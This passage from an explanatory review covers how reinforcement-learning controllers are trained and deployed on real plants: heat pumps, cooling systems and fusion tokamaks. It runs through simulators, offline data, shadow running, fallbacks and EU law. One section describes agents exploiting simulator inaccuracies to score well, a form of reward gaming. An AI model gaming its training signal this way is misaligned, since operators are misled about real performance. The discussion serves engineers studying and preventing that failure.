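Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, let a learning controller run the heat pump in an occupied Indiana house for a month in cold weather. It first learned to imitate the previous controller from historical data, so it did not have to start with random actions, and then adapted while in use. It used 20.9% less energy than a constant temperature setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%), but the occupants reported discomfort three times, once soon after the start and twice midway through the month. A conventional controller based on a fixed model saved 18.1% and kept the occupants acceptably comfortable. The researchers estimate that setting up the conventional controller in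 another house would take about five days of control work, compared with two for the learning controller.

The savings from these trials are hard to compare because they cover different equipment and use different measures. Luo and colleagues measured the energy used by whole chiller plants, Zhan and colleagues measured the energy used by cooling units relative to that used by the servers, and Meta counted only the energy used by fans. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may tell operators little about what they could save at their own sites.

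Some operators do not permit exploration. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built an agent to control the valves that supply cold water to a hotel's cooling units, but had "no licence to explore". Their first version learned from a simulator based on the building's records. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot, because the existing controller had opened them to cool the rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation between open valves and hot rooms instead of the valve's cooling effect, much as Model 2 may have done in the Google data centre.

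Their second version learns each night from recorded data, without a simulator, and a fixed limit prevents it from moving a valve by more than 10 percentage points every five minutes. It runs on 104 units, but only in "shadow" mode, where it recommends valve positions while the existing controller still sets them. After a 60-day test on recorded data, Ali and colleagues judged the agent fit to take control. They concluded that they had to let it move the valves to find out whether it is better than the existing controller.

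## Moving the exploration off the live plant

An agent can make its random choices in a simulator instead of on working equipment, or it can learn from records of what earlier controllers did. Engineers then run the finished policy on the plant with the random choices switched off. Either way, the policy can only be as good as the simulator or the records, and the plant may change after training ends.

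### Training in a varied simulator

Some of the hardest tests of this approach come from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines for nuclear fusion research that use magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas called a plasma. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat, but then any slight movement up or down grows exponentially unless the controller pushes back.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. In their most unstable experiment, a displacement of the plasma would have grown about fourfold every millisecond without control, too fast for random exploration on the machine. The agent therefore explored in a simulator, adding Gaussian noise to the voltage the network computed for each coil. Training usually took one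 to three days on 5,000 simulators running in parallel.

Before moving to the real machine, the researchers removed the noise and kept only the preferred voltages. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over control at a set moment. The network then set the voltages 10,000 times a second without further learning. In the first full test, the plasma's boundary was typically within 0.75 cm of its target, well inside the 2 cm goal.

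The simulator needed values for properties that no sensor measures directly, such as the plasma's electrical resistance. A policy trained with one fixed value might fail if the real value were different. At the start of each simulated run, the researchers therefore drew new values for three such properties from ranges based on past experiments, and did not show them to the agent. This method, called domain randomization, looks for the policy π that maximises

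E[ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ stands for the simulator's parameters, J is the policy's expected return with those parameters, and the average runs over the designer's chosen range.

The voltage controller from the electricity grid example shows the benefit and drawback of varying the simulator. Each step multiplies the voltage error by 1 − kx, where k is the controller's strength and x is the grid's sensitivity. If the simulator always uses x = 1, the best choice is k = 1, which removes the error in one step. But if the real x is 2.2, that controller makes the error 20% larger at every step. If the simulator instead draws x uniformly between 0.4 and 2.4, the k with the smallest average squared error is about 0.61. With x = 2.2, this controller shrinks the error to about a third of its size at each step. If x really is 1, however, it leaves 39% of the error after the first step, while the original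 controller leaves none.

*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the same trade-off for racing cars, where more randomization made the policy more robust but limited its performance. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), robotics teams have largely moved away from heavy randomization and now put more effort into measuring the real system accurately. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a compromise that uses recorded data from the real system to concentrate the randomization on plausible values.

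Randomization has some theoretical support. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions on the set of simulators, the total reward lost on the real system grows more slowly than the length of the run. But varying the parameters cannot make up for an effect that the simulator leaves out.

### Errors that an agent can exploit

Wear is one such effect. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list wear and material fatigue among the things that simulators typically omit. An agent trained in a simulator without wear loses nothing by moving a valve back and forth all day, so the designer has to add a penalty for movement. They also warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies, and define the performance gap as

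| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

which is the difference between the policy's expected returns in the simulator and on the real system.

This gap tends to make the simulator's results too optimistic, even if the simulator underestimates as often as it overestimates. Suppose 100 pump schedules would all save 10% of the electricity, and the simulator's errors for them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best schedule in the simulator will appear to save about 15%, because the search selects the schedule with the largest error in its favour. Testing it again in the same simulator would give the same 15%. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect simulation optimization bias and shows that it is never negative on average.

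A simulator can also be accurate on average and still mislead an agent. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model with 99% average accuracy may be wrong about one crucial event that an agent can learn to bring about repeatedly. They propose choosing the simulator M̂ that minimises

max | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

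where M is the real system, V_π is the value of policy π, and the maximum runs over all policies. One program searches for policies on which the simulator is most wrong, and another corrects the simulator there. In tests on control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. However, the corrections need real data from the conditions that the simulator predicts worst. On a plant, collecting those data would mean exploring exactly where engineers can least predict the result.

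Degrave and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They knew some of the conditions in which their simulator was unreliable, so they ended a simulated run with a large penalty whenever the plasma entered one, and the agent learned to avoid them. This works only for errors that the designers already know about.

Comparing a simulator with records of real operation can reveal errors in the simulator. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated two past experiments under the machine's ordinary controller. To match the records, they had to multiply the simulated position by 2.6 in one case and 2.3 in the other, and add measurement noise. Without these corrections, the simulation of the second experiment tended towards large swings or loss of control, although the real plasma had stayed within bounds.

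A standard technique from control engineering can correct part of the remaining error. If a policy keeps holding the plasma slightly too low, the controller can add up the error over time and push harder as the sum grows. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, gave their agent this running sum and substantially reduced the long-term error in the plasma current. Xing and colleagues made a similar addition, which cut their measure of accumulated error by almost four-fifths in a simulated experiment that the policy had not trained on.

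### Learning from historical records

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of records. Ordinary Q-learning does this badly because its target can use an overestimated value for an action that isn't in the records. An offline agent never tries that action, so it never corrects the error.

Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. One of the simplest is TD3+BC, which Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu proposed in 2021. For each recorded state s and action a, it scores the policy's own action π(s) by

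λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

and looks for the policy with the highest average score. The first term rewards actions with high estimated values, and the second penalizes distance from the recorded action. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the records show a pump at 60% speed whenever the tank is half full, and the network estimates that each extra percentage point of speed adds 0.5 to the value. Without the second term, the agent would choose full speed, relying on estimates for speeds that nobody has used. With λ = 20, it chooses 65%.

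The penalty does not guarantee that the chosen action is familiar. If operators used 50% speed half the time and 70% the other half, the formula treats them as if they had always used 60%, which may not appear in the records.

Another approach is to build a simulator from the records. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) used about 16,000 experiments on DIII-D, an American tokamak, to train 25 neural networks to predict how the plasma changes. They then trained an agent in simulation, picking one network at random for each run, so the agent did no exploring on the machine.

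To check whether the agent was exploiting these networks, they also tested it in a simulator based on a different type of network. The task was to control how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. In the first simulator, four elaborate policies all scored higher than a simple one that used only the latest measurements. In the second, only one of the four did. A designer who had used only the first simulator might have picked one of the other three.

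The records also contained smooth measurements that software had reconstructed after each experiment, whereas a live controller gets noisier ones. In the researchers' tests with simulated live measurements, a policy trained on the smooth data averaged a return of −1,032 on the rotation task, compared with −405 for a policy trained on simulated live data.

They then ran the final policy on DIII-D in two experiments. Its typical error was 20% of the average target for rotation and 52% for temperature. The temperature was already rising sharply when the policy took over. They describe the experiments as demonstrations, not as statistical evidence of an improvement.

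An agent may learn much less from an ordinary plant's records, because a fixed controller varies its actions too little, as in the cooling trials. An offline method that stays close to such records can do little more than copy the controller.

Records from an agent that has run the plant may not be much better. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) explain that caution in live facilities leads to data with little variety. The designers also have to negotiate how long the agent may explore, and the people running the facility often want it to start saving energy sooner.

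Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's past experiments but doubted that these were varied enough, especially for plasma shapes nobody had produced before. DIII-D's records are probably more varied than those of a pumping station, because physicists change conditions on purpose. Still, Zhan and colleagues' savings in a Chinese data centre show that records from a commercial plant can sometimes be enough.

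### From shadow running to closed loop

Neither a simulator nor a set of records can prove that a policy will work on the plant, so engineers introduce it in stages. Nine government agencies from seven countries give advice on this in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, and operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary. Combined with practice at the sites described earlier, it suggests four stages:

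1. **Tests away from production.** Engineers start with simple tests and move on to realistic ones that include real control hardware.
2. **Shadow running.** The policy receives live measurements and recommends actions, but the existing controller still operates the plant.
3. **Limited authority.** The policy controls part of the plant, or all of it for a short time, within narrow limits.
4. **Closed loop with a fallback.** The policy controls the plant, and an ordinary controller takes over if performance or safety falls below a set threshold.

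Shadow running can reveal faulty data connections and obviously bad recommendations. A policy that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 2,016 in a week. If none of them would break a known limit on the equipment's settings, engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 670 future recommendations would, provided the recommendations are independent and conditions stay the same. But engineers still don't know how the plant would respond to the recommendations. The existing controller also keeps the plant in its usual states, so the test doesn't cover the states that the policy's own actions could lead to.

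The guidance advises operators to limit how much an AI controls without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. A person could approve a cooling controller's 288 decisions a day, but not a tokamak controller's 10,000 decisions a second. For fast equipment, engineers have to set the limits beforehand and let an automatic system enforce them.

Xing and colleagues trained a policy to control the plasma in EXL-50U, a tokamak operated by the Chinese company ENN. The machine needed better control, since 38% of one series of 251 experiments ended in a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), and vertical movement caused 77% of those disruptions. The agent trained for 100,000 steps in a simulator, where a run simply ended if the plasma moved 5 cm from its target. The finished policy then took over from the ordinary controller in more than ten real experiments, but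 only for a set period.

In seven of these, the researchers compared the last 100 milliseconds under the ordinary controller with the first 100 under the policy. The average position error was mostly between 1 and 5 mm for both, and the policy used less voltage every time. The plasma's condition may have differed slightly between the two periods because one followed the other.

In one experiment, the policy stayed in control while the plasma current fell, and its performance visibly worsened. The plasma then moved a long way after the ordinary controller had taken over. The researchers exclude this movement from their results because the policy was no longer in control. Whatever caused it, engineers should test the switch back as carefully as the switch to the new policy, because a fallback controller helps only if it can handle the plant's state when it takes over.

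### Learned controllers in use in 2025 and 2026

Most recent learned controllers on working equipment run a policy that has already been trained. Some engineers retrain the policy between uses, so that it can learn from the plant without changing its behaviour while in control.

In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) moved exploration off the live plant for plasma shutdowns, during which falling current often brings the plasma closer to instability. They fitted a model to 311 past shutdowns, only five of them in the high-performance conditions they wanted to test. An agent then used the model to plan each shutdown in advance.

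In one experiment, small errors in the plasma's distance from the wall made it unstable, and the shutdown failed. The researchers added random errors of this kind to the simulator, and later plans withstood similar errors on the machine. On the final day, all four shutdowns succeeded, including two at a current 20% higher than before. The study involved only nine experiments. The researchers also discovered what the simulator lacked only after a real failure, which a research machine can tolerate more easily than a large reactor.

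The table compares this work with other recent examples:

| Controller | Main source of training | Role on real equipment | Learns while in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXL-50U plasma position (Xing and colleagues) | Simulator | Control for short periods | No |
| DIII-D plasma rotation and temperature (Sonker and colleagues) | Model fitted to records | Control in two experiments | No |
| TCV shutdown (Wang and colleagues) | Model fitted to records | Plans made in advance | No, but retrained between days |
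| Chinese data centre (Zhan and colleagues) | Records | Control of a room's cooling units | No |
| Hotel cooling valves (Ali and colleagues) | Records, updated nightly | Recommendations only | Not in control |
| House heat pump (Mulayim and colleagues) | Records, then live operation | Control for a month | Yes |
| Data-centre air (Benitez) | Small changes on live equipment | Control within a safe range | Yes |

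The two controllers that learned on live equipment managed indoor temperature or humidity, where small errors do little harm.

Other work in fusion has been done only in simulation. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained one policy to control a plasma's stored energy and magnetic structure together, and they suggest that it could transfer to a real machine.

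The electricity grid switching agents described earlier also ran only in simulation, in Grid2Op. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Supporting an operator is closer to shadow running than to automatic control.

The evidence for water networks and chemical plants is weaker. Neither the simulated water network in Gym4ReaL nor the survey by Bloor and colleagues shows that agents now explore on working systems of either kind.

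### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on high-risk AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

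An AI program that stops a pump when the pressure gets too high would clearly fit this definition. A controller that only saves electricity might not, if other systems would prevent its failure from causing harm. The definition also covers the consequences of failure, so a controller could fit it even if it is called an energy-saving tool.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. There are now two dates:

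- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists critical infrastructure among these uses.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI that is built into products or serves as a safety component of a product, according to the law firm VdA.

The first date applies to a safety component used to run a town's water supply, and the second may apply to one that a manufacturer builds into a machine. Standards such as IEC 61508 already cover electronic safety systems, with or without AI. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

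### When the plant changes

A policy that passes every test can still go out of date as the plant changes. Records from the DIII-D tokamak span more than a decade, during which engineers upgraded its sensors, controls and walls several times, so the early data describe a somewhat different machine. Wang and colleagues say that tokamaks drift considerably in practice, partly because the condition of the walls changes. Other systems change too, as pumps wear, pipes collect deposits and towns grow.

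CISA advises operators to watch for this drift and to update and validate their models regularly. Monitoring can detect that the present policy is doing worse than before, but not that a different action has become better. Suppose a cooling plant runs one fan at high speed, and a technician repairs a second fan, so that running both at low speed would now use less power. Power use under the old policy doesn't change, so no alarm goes off, and the improvement won't appear in the records unless the policy tries both fans.

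Retraining on routine records may even make the simulator worse. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) warns that a policy which doesn't excite the system enough can lead to bad updates of the simulator's parameters. An agent that explores only in simulation therefore still needs some varied data from the plant.

Engineers can collect these data through occasional planned tests instead of constant random actions. Suppose a plant's power use varies by about 5 kW between five-minute intervals for unrelated reasons, and engineers want to compare the present setting with one alternative. If they use each setting for 200 intervals in random order, the typical error in the measured difference is

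5 × √(2/200) = 0.5 kW

which is small enough to detect a difference of about 1 kW. The test takes 33 hours, or 0.4% of a year, and only half of that time is at the unfamiliar setting. This assumes that the intervals are independent and that the plant settles quickly after each change. A slower plant would need longer intervals.

As in a probing test on a grid, the engineers choose a setting they expect to be safe and a suitable time to try it. They can then use the results to correct the simulator, retrain the policy in it, and run the new policy in shadow mode before it replaces the old one.
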